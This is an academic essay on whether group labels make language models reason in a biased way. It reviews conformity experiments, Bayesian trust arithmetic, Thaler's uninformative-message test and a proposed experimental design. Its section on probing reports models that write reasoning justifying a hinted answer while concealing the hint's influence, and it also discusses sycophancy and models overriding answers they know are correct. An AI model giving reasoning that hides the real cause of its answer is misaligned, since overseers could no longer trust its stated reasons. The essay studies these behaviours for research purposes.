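Suppose a model, answering alone, holds the right answer at odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Seven peers then all give the same wrong answer. If the model treats them as independent, and each peer's answer counts 1.2 to 1 in favour of the wrong option, the odds on the right answer become

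9 ÷ 1.2⁷ = 9 ÷ 3.58 ≈ 2.5

The wrong answer now has a probability of about 28%, so the model keeps its own answer. If each peer's answer is instead 1.5-to-1 evidence for the wrong answer, the odds in favor of the model's own answer fall to 9 ÷ 17.1, or about 0.53. The wrong answer then has a probability of about 65%, so the model switches to it.

The two cases differ very little in the reliability the model assigns to its peers. On a question with two options, a weight of 1.2 to 1 is right for a peer who is correct 54.5% of the time, and 1.5 to 1 is right for one who is correct 60% of the time. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same weights are right for peers who are correct about 29% and 33% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. A label that slightly raised the peers' assigned reliability could therefore flip the model's choice without motivated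 reasoning.

The prompt that Soffer and colleagues used told the model only that it had been "assigned to Group Blue", without saying that the assignment was random. A model could assume that the groups reflect ability, as Tajfel's schoolboys did, and that its own group is the better one. It would then have a reason to trust members of its group, which the colour alone does not seem to provide.

Some evidence fits the trust explanation. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models conformed more in subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects, according to Soffer and colleagues. The paper leaves open whether models conform for human-like reasons or only because they are unsure. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models conformed readily when the peers' answer was close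 to the one they would have given on their own, and hardly at all when it was far away. Someone weighing evidence would do the same, since a few peers can change an uncertain judgment but not a firm belief.

Other results do not fit the idea that the models count peers as independent votes. If each peer multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by 1.2, its probability in the example would reach 22% with five peers and 41% with ten. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity* found that going from five to ten peers often made no significant difference and sometimes lowered conformity. The models may have treated agreeing peers as copies of one another, which would be sensible, or they may not have been weighing votes at all.

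Allies, the peers who give the right answer, provide another check. If one of the seven peers is an ally, that vote cancels one of the six wrong votes and leaves a net five. At 1.5 to 1 per vote, the probability of the wrong answer falls from 65% to 46%, so the model should return to the right one. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models with at least 27 billion parameters behaved roughly like this. Without group labels, their conformity fell from 7.1% with no allies to 6.0% with one, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three. But among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the first ally raised conformity from 10.4% to 13.5%. Trust cannot explain that increase unless the models treated a peer's correct answer as evidence against that answer.

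### Measuring trust directly

Researchers can also ask a model how reliable a source is before it uses the source's information. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game that has an exact answer. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model sees a chip from an unknown urn, then receives another participant's report of the colour of a second chip from the same urn. It states how likely the participant is to report truthfully, then estimates which urn the chips came from.

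Suppose 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, and 80% of those in the blue urn are blue. A red chip that the model sees directly favours the red urn by 4 to 1. A report of a red chip from a participant who is truthful 80% of the time favours it by only 0.68 to 0.32, or about 2.1 to 1. If the participant is truthful half the time, the report gives no information about the urn.

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, changing only the description of the participant. The model treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions with no description, 17% of those describing a white elementary-school boy, and 77% of those describing a Black one. Models often justified this with the claim that they had not used race in their assessment. When they did estimate reliability, their estimates were slightly higher for Black participants than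 for white ones, so average estimates would have hidden the problem.

The experiment suggests a way to interpret low conformity to an out-group, although it did not involve the model's own group. A model that ignored every Green answer as worthless would keep its own answer, and so would appear to resist the out-group. Arnold and colleagues also had five configurations play twelve rounds in which the models learned whether each report was true and received a score for their trust. When reporters had identical records, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of the five configurations. Repeating this with Blue and Green reporters would help identify why a label has an effect. If the label affects only presumed reliability, the gap in trust between Blue and Green reporters should shrink as evidence about each reporter accumulates.

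### Obedience to an assigned role

In the legal experiment by Cho and colleagues, a model playing a defence attorney may have weighed the evidence fairly and then written the one-sided text its role required. Human lawyers routinely do this without believing their clients are innocent.

A role can also change a model's reasoning without serving anyone's interests. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) gave models personas and then asked them ordinary reasoning questions. A model playing a physically disabled person scored on average 33% lower than when it played an able-bodied person, and the effect appeared on 96% of the question sets. The model was acting out a stereotype, and its wrong answers did not benefit disabled people.

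Obedience is the hardest of the four rival explanations to rule out, because a model playing a loyal partisan could show all three marks. Human participants may also give their party's answer while knowing that it is wrong, so researchers often pay them for correct answers. Payment gives a model no obvious reason to drop its role, so an experimenter would need another method, such as telling the model to step out of the role and estimate a probability from the same evidence. If the slant disappeared, the model had probably been playing a role. If the slant remained, role-playing would be less likely, though still possible.

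By contrast, obedience cannot explain the slanted reasoning of the models that Howe and Carroll trained, because those models were disobeying the principles in their prompts.

Another form of obedience is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which training on people's preferences can encourage. Soffer and colleagues argue that it does not explain their results. The peers in the prompt are third parties, and training did not reward the model for pleasing them. Sycophancy also would not explain why a model agrees less with Green peers than with unlabelled ones. A model that had learned to please people should follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed majorities of AI assistants more. These are good reasons to doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation.

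### Copying a visible norm

A model can also copy its group's behaviour without regard for the group's interest. Chen's agents copied their own group's habit of favouring the other side, even though this lost their group points. Most conformity experiments cannot distinguish following a norm from serving an interest, because the model's only information about its group is the answer the members gave. To separate the two, an experimenter could have Blue members endorse a claim that is bad for Blue, such as that Green did better in a contest. A model that copies norms should accept the claim more readily because Blue members endorsed it, while one reasoning in Blue's interest should look for flaws in it.

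In the preprint *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to show that models conform in order to fit in. They had six models vote on whether a meeting of 20 people should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that the people it had consulted wanted the other. The researchers counted how often each model voted against that preference under several conditions.

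One comparison varied a single sentence, which said the ballot was either secret or named. The named ballot raised conformity in four of the six models. Telling models that the vote would count in their performance review, rather than only that it was public, raised conformity in five. The named ballot had little effect on GPT-5.1, but the performance review had a strong effect.

Trust cannot easily explain these differences, because whether a ballot is secret does not affect how much the other voters know about fruit. Bito and colleagues tested trust separately by telling models that the others had examined the room's wall colour and lighting, which also raised conformity in five models. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to any of these changes.

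The results show that models respond to an audience as well as to information, but a model that reads about a performance review may just be playing the part of a cautious employee. The vote also had no right answer, so siding with the majority was not a mistake. The researchers repeated each prompt 120 times, but they turned off or nearly turned off randomness in five of the six models. Most repetitions would therefore have given the same vote, so repeating the prompts is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a different wording.

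Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the larger Llama model. At each layer, or stage of calculation, they recorded the internal activity just before the vote with the named ballot, with the better-informed peers, and with neither. They subtracted the activity with neither from each of the other two, which gave a direction of change for each condition. They compared the two directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers.

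The two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms. However, a model would probably process a sentence about ballots differently from one about wall colour even if neither affected its vote, because the sentences have different meanings. Comparing two differently worded sentences about the ballot would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity* does not contradict this result, although it found more conformity in its "informational" setting than in its "normative" one. It uses those terms for whether the peers chose words that the model itself prefers, not for secrecy or evaluation, so the two papers tested different things.

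### Shallow word association

The last rival explanation does not require the model to have any idea of a group. In the colour experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the system prompt contained the words "Group Blue", and in some versions the same words appeared beside each peer's answer. Language models are very good at picking up repeated text, so "Blue" in one place may simply make a line containing "Blue" more influential. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the models categorise themselves as members or make only a shallow association between a label and an expected answer. They say both possibilities are consistent with their finding that meaningless colours had a larger effect than real model families.

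In one test by Bito and colleagues, models read about past meetings in which a speaker in a green shirt had repeatedly won support. They were then given a proposal from a different speaker, who wore either a green or a yellow shirt. Three of the six models conformed more to the speaker in green, one conformed less, and two never conformed. The researchers compare this to the way people can come to see an irrelevant trait as a sign of status. But a model that had only linked the word "green" with winning proposals would behave the same way.

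Word matching does not explain everything, because it predicts that a shared label will always help, and Chen's agents could turn against their own label. But that experiment was about sharing points, and none of the studies described here shows the same reversal for accepting claims. Researchers could test word matching by keeping the word in the prompt without assigning the model to a group, for instance by telling it that the study's logo is blue. If Blue peers were still just as influential, group membership would not be the cause.

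### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for years about whether similar results in people show motivated reasoning. One well-known case is "motivated numeracy", the idea that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, to protect beliefs they value. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) tested this by asking people to interpret a small table of results, which was about a skin cream for some and a gun-control law for others.

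In this task, it is easy to compare counts instead of rates. Suppose 225 of 300 patients who use a cream improve, as do 105 of 125 who don't use it. Patients do better without the cream (84% improve) than with it (75%), but the cream seems to work because 225 is the largest number. Kahan and colleagues found that people with good numerical skills made this mistake less often, but in the gun-control version they avoided it mainly when the correct reading suited their politics. Political disagreement about the data was therefore greatest among the most skilled.

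Later researchers have tested the finding, including Persson and colleagues in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration policy. They found that people's values influenced how they read the data, but did not find that more numerate people were more polarised. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether one study that reported a failure to replicate the effect was similar enough to the original to be a convincing test.

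Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raised another problem, which even a perfect replication would not solve. People on opposite political sides usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a surprising result. So they may treat the same evidence differently because of their prior beliefs rather than because of what they want to be true.

Suppose two people both think a new study of a policy has a 70% chance of being sound. They agree that a sound study gets the answer right 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. One thinks the policy is 80% likely to work, and the other thinks it is only 20% likely. The study reports that the policy doesn't work. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability, the first person should now think the study is about 55% likely to be sound, and the second about 78%. They judge the same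 study differently, in line with their politics, though neither has made a mistake.

Models have the same problem. GPT-4o gives left-leaning answers without a persona, so it may doubt a conservative finding because it expects the finding to be false. Assigning the model a party does not solve this, because the persona can include the party's supposed beliefs about facts. A model playing a Republican might doubt a study because Republicans would find its result implausible, without any further bias in favour of the party.

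### A message with nothing to infer

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoids the problem of prior beliefs. Participants first answered a factual question with a number. In one question, they were told that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate in 2016. They had to give their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They could earn more by answering honestly.

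A computer then chose one of two sources at random. "True News" always told the truth and "Fake News" never did. The source reported that the answer was either above or below the participant's median, and the participant estimated the chance that the message came from True News.

The message contains no information about which source sent it. Let p be the participant's initial probability that the source is honest. An honest source says "above" if the true answer is above the median, which the participant considers to have a probability of ½. A dishonest source says "above" if the true answer is below the median, which also has a probability of ½. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is honest after the message "above" is

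(p × ½) ÷ (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

The calculation for "below" is the same. A participant who began at 50% should still be at 50% after either message, whatever they believe about crime. This depends on the number being a true median. If the participant thought the answer was 70% likely to be above it, an "above" message should raise their trust from 50% to 70%, and differences in prior beliefs would matter again.

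The design also rules out some ordinary errors. People often react too little to evidence, or cling too firmly to what they already believe, but neither habit makes them treat "above" differently from "below" when both messages are uninformative. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner behaves as if there were an extra piece of evidence:

log odds after the message = log odds before + φ × m

Here m is positive for a welcome message and negative for an unwelcome one, and φ is the weight the person gives to the motive. If φ is zero, the formula gives the Bayesian answer.

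Thaler tested about 1,000 Americans on nine political topics. Participants thought messages favouring their own party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was significant on eight of the nine topics, and a replication a year later confirmed the main results. If the estimates were centred on 50%, a 9-point gap would mean that participants multiplied the odds that a welcome message came from True News by about 1.2. They trusted messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, less than messages favouring their party and more than messages against it.

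Participants also trusted false messages more than true ones on the political topics. This follows if motives had already distorted their first guesses. Someone who wants the crime rate to be high will tend to guess too high, so the true message, that the rate is below their guess, is unwelcome.

The experiment does not show that belonging to a party causes the bias, because Thaler could not assign people to parties, and Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways. It also relies on Thaler having correctly identified which answers each side would like to be true. But it comes much closer to isolating a motive than comparing how the two parties judge the same study.

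### What a model version would require

An experimenter can assign a model to a group at random, which Thaler could not do with people. The question should concern something in which the groups have opposite interests and about which the model knows little, such as how many of 200 puzzles Blue solved in a contest with Green. The test would then go as follows:

1. The experimenter assigns the model to Blue or Green and finds its median for the number of puzzles that Blue solved.
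2. A source that is equally likely to be always right or always wrong says that the true number is above or below that median.
3. The model estimates the probability that the source is honest.
4. The experimenter repeats this with both messages and both groups.

A model that reasons in its group's favour should trust "above" more than "below" when it belongs to Blue, and do the opposite when it belongs to Green. A general preference for the word "above" would not reverse with group membership. The source must have no group label, because otherwise trust in the source's group could again explain the result. The prompt includes no peers, so the model has no norm to copy.

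The median a model states may not be the number that divides its expectations in half. The experimenter could check this in separate conversations by asking whether the answer is above various numbers and finding the point where the model is equally inclined to say yes and no. The experimenter must do this after telling the model its group. If membership in Blue makes the model expect Blue to do well, the median will then be higher to match, and the message will still be uninformative.

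A neutral question about a group unconnected to either side would show whether the model understands the task. Refusals would also be a problem, as Pate and colleagues found with political questions. Obedience is still the main alternative explanation, since a model playing a loyal Blue might also say that it trusts good news about Blue. None of the group-label experiments described so far used a test of this kind.

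### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare answers, but Kunda's account also covers the reasoning that leads to them. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, a preprint from March 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for signs of rationalisation in models' internal activity. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer presented as the model's own earlier one, or a tag in the question's formatting that marked one option as correct. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

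The researchers called a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen something else without the hint. They called it "aligned" if the model chose the hinted option both times, and "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite a hint for another one. They mostly left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. In the remaining motivated cases, the model argued for the hinted option as though it had reached that answer independently.

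Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from a model's internal activity. They tested the probes on new questions and measured success with the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65 to 82%. They separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied after the reasoning did clearly better than GPT-5 nano for Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly better for Llama.

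Another test used a probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen, on one set of questions with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, even when the text never mentions the hint.

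These results make it plausible that some written reasoning justifies an answer the model was already likely to give. But a successful early probe does not prove that the answer was already fixed. Hints are more likely to change an answer when the model is unsure, so a probe might succeed partly by detecting uncertainty. The researchers say they do not know which features the probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour.

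Their definition of "motivated" is also broader than Kunda's. A model may have good reason to follow an expert on a hard question, and some of the switches must have been to the correct answer because the researchers hinted at every option in turn. The hinted option also doesn't serve anyone's interest. The experiment detects reasoning that leaves out a cause of the answer, which is only part of motivated reasoning.

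Neither Mirtaheri and Belkin nor Bito and colleagues tested whether group identity leads a model to rationalise a conclusion. Bito's models did not write any reasoning, and their prompts came closest to a group identity when they described the other voters as regular members of the model's team. An experimenter could combine the two methods by replacing the hint with an answer from either Blue or Green peers, then checking whether probes trained on ordinary hints also detect rationalisation when a model follows its own group. Mirtaheri and Belkin also cite a 2025 paper by Dash and colleagues that reports human-like motivated reasoning in models with personas, but obedience to the role is again a possible explanation.

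### Can there be a bias without a motive?

In an appendix, Soffer and colleagues argue that models show group bias without having a motive for it. Humans evolved in small groups where it was an advantage to trust their own group, doubt strangers and copy the majority. A language model has no group to belong to, no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by disagreeing with the majority. Soffer and colleagues think it probably learned the bias from human writing.

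They suggest that this could explain why group labels matter less when models reason before answering, since a statistical habit should be easier to override than an evolved drive. But reasoning may just make the model more confident in its own answer. In the odds calculation, if the model starts at 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, seven peers whose answers each count 1.2 to 1 raise the probability of the wrong answer to about 3%, and seven whose answers each count 1.5 to 1 raise it to about 15%. The model would keep its answer in both cases, even though it still gave one group's answers more weight.

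On a functional definition, the origin of a bias does not settle whether it is motivated. Evolution may explain why people favour their own side, but we can tell whether a juror judged the evidence unfairly without knowing that history, by comparing how she treats equally good evidence for and against the conclusion she favours. We can test a model in the same way. A habit learned from text could also meet this test, because human writing contains a great deal of one-sided argument as well as descriptions of loyalty. A model with such a habit could show all three marks without wanting anything.

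A model could do this, but the models in this experiment may not have. Soffer and colleagues are right not to call the effect motivated reasoning, but the better reason to avoid the term is that their experiment did not test how the models handled evidence.

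## Which controls would separate induced from inherited bias?

An experimenter has to compare how the same model weighs the same evidence in different social contexts to show that a group label changes its reasoning. They also have to repeat the comparison on models trained on different text to show how far the result depends on training. Existing studies each do part of this. Chen varied the context but measured how agents shared points, not how they weighed evidence. Itzhak and colleagues varied the training, but their scores for in-group bias changed greatly between training runs. A single experiment could vary both context and training.

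### The basic experiment

The first stage uses one model with fixed weights:

1. The experimenter collects claims that have recorded answers but are not common knowledge, for instance that one remote lake is deeper than another. Half of the claims are true.
2. For each claim, the experimenter writes two short survey reports, one supporting it and one contradicting it. Both surveys use the same method, the same number of measurements and the same margin of error.
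3. A program assigns the model to Group Blue or Group Green at random, and the prompt says that the assignment was random.
4. The prompt says which group the participant who put forward the claim belongs to, and which group wins a prize if the claim is true.
5. The model rates the quality of each report from 0 to 100, then says whether the claim is true.
6. The program repeats the question in new conversations, once for each context.

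In the in-group condition, the claim comes from the model's own group, and in the out-group condition, it comes from the other group. Each condition has two versions, because either group may win the prize. A neutral prompt mentions no groups and no prize. A second neutral prompt assigns the model to a group but gives the other participant no label, to test whether the assignment alone has an effect. Soffer and colleagues used only the first kind of neutral prompt, so they could not measure that effect.

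The test should use claims that the model partly knows. Bose showed gpt-oss-120B a suggested number before it estimated a quantity. On general-knowledge questions the number typically had no effect, while on questions about invented quantities the model more or less repeated it. Bose points out that repeating the only number available may be rational. Claims that the model gets right 60 to 80% of the time on its own would leave room for an effect without making the model depend entirely on the prompt. Every model should also get the same claims. Soffer and colleagues tested each model only on questions it could already answer, so weaker models may have been given easier questions.

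Two equally strong reports, one supporting a claim and one contradicting it, should cancel out. If the supporting report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, the contradicting one divides them by 3, and a model that started at 60% should finish at 60%. The experimenter can check that the reports are balanced by having the model rate them in separate conversations that mention no groups, and can swap incidental details between the two reports in half of the trials.

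A model that already leans towards a claim may reasonably find the supporting report more credible. The experiment therefore measures how the ratings change when a different group stands to gain:

- Scrutiny gap = rating of the supporting report − rating of the contradicting report
- Induced scrutiny = scrutiny gap when the model's own group gains from the claim − scrutiny gap when the other group gains

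Suppose the model rates the reports 68 and 57 when its own group would win the prize, and 61 and 63 when the other group would. The gaps are 11 and −2, so the induced scrutiny is the difference between them, 13 points. If the gap in the neutral condition is 4, the model is 7 points more favourable to its own group's interest than in that condition, and 6 points less favourable to the other's. The same subtraction, applied to the share of claims the model accepts, gives the effect on its answers.

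Asking for ratings first can reveal a change in scrutiny before the model answers. But giving ratings might make the model more careful, so some trials should ask only for the answer. The prompt should not add a personality, because in Bose's experiments, one sentence describing the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement eliminated conformity in all three models tested.

### Controls and the explanations they remove

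A positive result in this experiment could have a simpler explanation than motivated reasoning. Each control in the table changes one feature of the prompt, and the last column gives the result to expect if the simpler explanation fully accounts for the effect.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Expected result if that explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the group labels | Associations of the word | The bias stays with "Blue" when the model moves to Green |
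| Put the labels on files instead of people | Mere similarity | The bias is just as large when nobody belongs to a group |
| State that both groups are equally reliable | Trust | The difference between the groups disappears |
| Set the group's interest for or against the true answer | Copying | The model follows its own group's claim whoever gains |
| Reword the prompt | Phrasing | The effect appears only in some wordings |
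| Hide the hypothesis | Acting the part | The effect appears only when the model knows what the study is about |

Swapping labels is easy, and the effect Soffer and colleagues measured persisted after the swap. Drawing new names for every trial would be better still, so that no single pair of words determines the result. Chen did something similar by reshuffling the names for every simulated society. Experiments with several model families can also shuffle the family names, as *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* did.

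Labelling files instead of participants tests whether group membership matters at all. The system prompt could say that the conversation is stored in the Blue folder, and that the claim comes from a document in the Blue or the Green folder. The word "Blue" then appears in the same places as before, but no one belongs to a group. *Truth or Tribe* cannot make this distinction, because it defined the in-group by similarity between personas instead of arbitrary labels. None of the studies described so far labelled files.

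The prompt could equalise trust by listing 20 earlier answers from each group, 14 of them correct in each list. This is more convincing than simply stating that the groups are equally reliable, although models did respond to stated safety credentials in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. The experimenter should also ask the model how reliable each participant is. If its estimates for the two groups are equal and it still favours its own side, presumed reliability cannot explain the difference. Thaler's test with uninformative messages would be a further check.

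The prize separates copying from motivated reasoning because it is independent of who makes the claim. In half of the trials with groups, a participant makes a claim that would lose their own group the prize, so copying the group and serving its interest lead to opposite answers.

The answer that benefits the model's group must also be chosen independently of which answer is true. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when the true answer benefits its group and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its average accuracy is 70%, which might be the same as its accuracy without any groups. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the 20-point difference.

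Chen's other controls (choices that require giving up points, scripted histories and aliases) are meant for agents that share points over many rounds. They are unnecessary here because each conversation is new and the model has nothing to give away.

Rewording a prompt can change the size of an effect even when the effect survives. When *The PIMMUR Principles* removed an instruction to show confirmation bias from a simulation of fake news, the share of agents who believed the news fell by 23 percentage points. With reworded prompts, the difference was 16 points, about a third smaller. Experimenters should treat wordings as a sample, as they do questions, and report how the effect varies across at least four or five of them.

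### Keeping the hypothesis out of the prompt

Bose's version of Asch's experiment shows how much a model's knowledge of the study can affect its answers. Five scripted peers gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described this as a routine group task, but it conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt described it as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In those conforming responses, the model stated the right answer and then overrode it to follow the group.

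The effect of the name fell to 39.2% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, which are less likely to appear in accounts of the experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed with or without the name, so not every model acts the part. The word "conformity" may also have served as an instruction. Bose suggests misnaming the conformity task, for instance as a study of anchoring, but has not yet done so. If the model then behaved like a subject in an anchoring study, it would be following the name rather than the situation.

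*The PIMMUR Principles* turns this concern and several others into six requirements for simulations with language models, whose initials form the title:

- Profile: agents should have different backgrounds, not all be copies of one default assistant.
- Interaction: agents should react to what others do, not to a summary supplied by the researcher.
- Memory: agents should keep what they learn and revise it over time.
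- Minimal-Control: the prompt should describe the situation without steering agents towards a result.
- Unawareness: agents should not know the hypothesis, the design or how the researchers will score them.
- Realism: researchers who claim that agents resemble people should compare them with data from real societies, not only with a theory.

Only 14 of the 576 studies in the audit met all six criteria. Among studies that reported enough to judge, 46.7% met Minimal-Control and 37.7% met Unawareness. These percentages are approximate because six language models did much of the judging. On Minimal-Control, the models' agreement with human judges was only moderate, averaging 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

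Minimal-Control and Unawareness are the most important requirements for an experiment on induced bias. Realism and Memory matter less when the claim is about how one model answers a single question. Profile conflicts with the design because a detailed background would give the model another identity. The experimenter can get diversity by testing more models instead.

The audit also repeated five published simulations, and one shows how much awareness can contribute. In it, groups of three agents decided who was a friend and who was an enemy. According to balance theory, these groups settle into stable patterns, such as two friends who share an enemy. In the original version, where the prompt listed everyone's relationships, 60.7% of the groups were balanced. The share fell to 34.4% in a version where agents had to work out the relationships from conversation and the other requirements were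 also met. Changing the form of interaction alone made almost no difference. The fall reached 14 points with diverse profiles and 26 points with prompts that concealed the theory.

The Interaction requirement is harder to accept for this purpose. In another of the five simulations, the original prompt gave a model the number of agents who had chosen each answer. When the researchers replaced these counts with a discussion, models changed their answers less often. They conclude that the original herd behaviour was probably an artefact. But models might have followed the majority less because its opinion is harder to identify from a discussion than from counts. Soffer and colleagues argue that scripted peers are acceptable because a live peer's answer also reaches the model as text. A script is better for isolating the effect of a label, because live peers might say different things under different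 labels.

An experimenter can test for awareness by showing several models the complete prompt and asking them to guess the aim. In the audit, a study failed if at least half of the six models guessed correctly. A prompt about Blue and Green groups would probably fail, since most conformity studies did. A more ordinary setting might pass, such as one where the model checks facts for "review team 4" and the claim comes from "review team 7". Many of the questions should be fillers with no prize at stake.

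The model has to know which team would gain, but this information is also a hint. *The PIMMUR Principles* allows a study of anchoring to include the anchor, but says the study should not tell the model to pay attention to it. Similarly, the prompt can include a table of prizes but should not tell the model to care about its team's success. The model might also overlook the prize. To rule this out, the program can afterwards ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, which team would have won.

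### Varying the training and the architecture

An effect that passes all these controls depends on the context, but the controls establish this only for the model tested. Four comparisons would show how the effect's strength depends on what the model learned and how it was designed.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Feasible with open models? |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture trained on different text | Architecture, size and post-training | Yes for small models, which researchers would have to train themselves |
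| Different architectures trained on the same text | Text, amount of training and post-training | Yes for small models, with the same drawback |
| One model before and after post-training | Pretrained weights | Yes, with existing models |
| Text with and without talk of group loyalty | Architecture, amount of text and range of topics | Only in part |

Itzhak and colleagues rejected the first comparison as unrealistic and swapped fine-tuning datasets instead. Hu and colleagues gave a similar reason in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* for not training models from scratch on text without group bias. A university laboratory could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 this way, but a model that small may be unable to follow a prompt about groups, prizes and survey reports. A null result would then be weak evidence about larger models.

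Comparing architectures has the same drawback. It also requires models with fundamentally different designs, and most model families are variants of the transformer. Comparing two transformers with different numbers of layers would show whether size or shape matters, but not whether the effect depends on using a transformer.

Comparing a model before and after post-training is the easiest control to run now. Hu and colleagues used three suitable pairs of model families: OPT and OPT-IML, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, and Pythia and Dolly 2.0. Because a pretrained model may not follow instructions, the experimenter can write the task as a document to complete, with a few solved examples, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. Both versions need this format, and both must do clearly better than chance on claims that involve no groups. Otherwise, a change in ability could be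 mistaken for a change in bias.

Every version also needs several training runs. In the 12 runs by Itzhak and colleagues, the in-group scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26 between runs that differed only in the random seed. If a new measure varied as much, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two training sets would take nearly 30 runs of each. That many runs is possible for brief fine-tuning but very expensive for pretraining, so a more stable measure is essential.

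### Why filtering cannot settle the question

Training a model on text without any talk of group loyalty seems the most direct test of inherited bias, but no filter could remove all such text. If the label still had an effect, the model would seem not to have learned the bias from people. A program can find sentences that praise "us" or insult "them", but it would have much more trouble with a novel in which a woman believes her brother over the police, or a football report that blames every defeat on the referee. Neither has to mention loyalty, but a model could learn from both to judge claims by who makes them.

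Partial filtering may also achieve little. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Twitter posts, removing half of the biased sentences made little difference. An experimenter who removed 50, 90 and 99% of the relevant text therefore could not assume that the effect would fall linearly, or use the trend to predict the result of removing all of it.

The test is more informative if the effect shrinks. Filtering also removes much writing about politics, war and sport, so the comparison model's training data should have the same amount of text removed on the same topics, chosen without regard to loyalty. If the filtered model responds less to group labels than this comparison model, text about loyalty contributes to its susceptibility. If the two respond equally, either the filter missed too much text about loyalty or the effect has another source, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

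Adding training text is cheaper and might give a clearer answer. Researchers could further train two copies of an open model, each on a different set of invented stories that never mention Blue, Green or lakes. In the first set, people judge their own group's claims less critically than other groups' claims. In the second, they judge their own group's claims most critically. If the second copy became more critical of claims that benefit its own group, this would show that training text can set the direction of the effect as well as its strength.

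### Putting the causes in one regression

A regression estimates how much each cause changes the result while it takes the others into account. For the model's final answers, a suitable one is

log odds of accepting the claim = b₀ + b₁I + b₂E + b₃T + b₄A + b₅(I × T) + b₆(I × A) + b₇(T × A) + b₈(I × T × A) + q + w + r

I (interest) and E (endorsement) describe the context. I is +½ if the model's own group gains from the claim, −½ if the other group gains and 0 if neither does. E is +½ if the claim comes from the model's own group, −½ if it comes from the other group and 0 if the participant has no label. T is −½ for one training text and +½ for the other, and A takes the same values for the two architectures. The terms q, w and r allow for differences between questions, wordings and training runs, including differences in the effect of context. A full version would also multiply E by T and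 A.

Here b₁ is the average induced effect of the group's interest, and b₂ is the effect of who makes the claim. b₃ and b₄ are the inherited differences. The interactions b₅ and b₆ measure how much susceptibility depends on training text and on architecture, and b₈ shows whether the influence of the text itself differs between architectures. A second regression, of the scrutiny gap, tests whether the group's interest changes how the model judges evidence.

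Hu and colleagues used a regression of this type to test whether training on partisan posts changed the difference between "we" and "they" sentences. For in-group solidarity, the interaction is the score after that training divided by the score before it, 4.61 ÷ 1.86, or about 2.5.

Separating the effect of training text (T) from that of architecture (A) requires at least four kinds of model, with two architectures each trained on the same two texts. Existing models such as Llama and Qwen are not enough, because they differ in both. Soffer and colleagues could not even separate the effect of model family from that of size, because too few of their 12 models were the same size but from different families.

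The table shows how to read the main patterns, assuming that the controls have already ruled out the simpler explanations they test.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| b₃ or b₄ is large, but b₁, b₂ and the interactions are near zero | The models have inherited different leanings, and the context has no effect |
| b₂ is positive and b₁ is near zero | Models follow their group's claims but do not serve its interest |
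| b₁ is positive for answers but not for the scrutiny gap | The group's interest changes what the model says, not how it rates the evidence |
| b₁ is positive for both, and the interactions are near zero | The context induces biased reasoning to a similar degree in all the models tested |
| b₁ is positive for both, and b₅ is large | The context induces biased reasoning, and its strength depends on the training text |
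| b₁ is positive for both, and b₆ is large | The context induces biased reasoning, and its strength depends on the architecture |

Even the fourth result would not show that the effect is independent of human text, because both sets of training text would contain examples of people siding with their own group.

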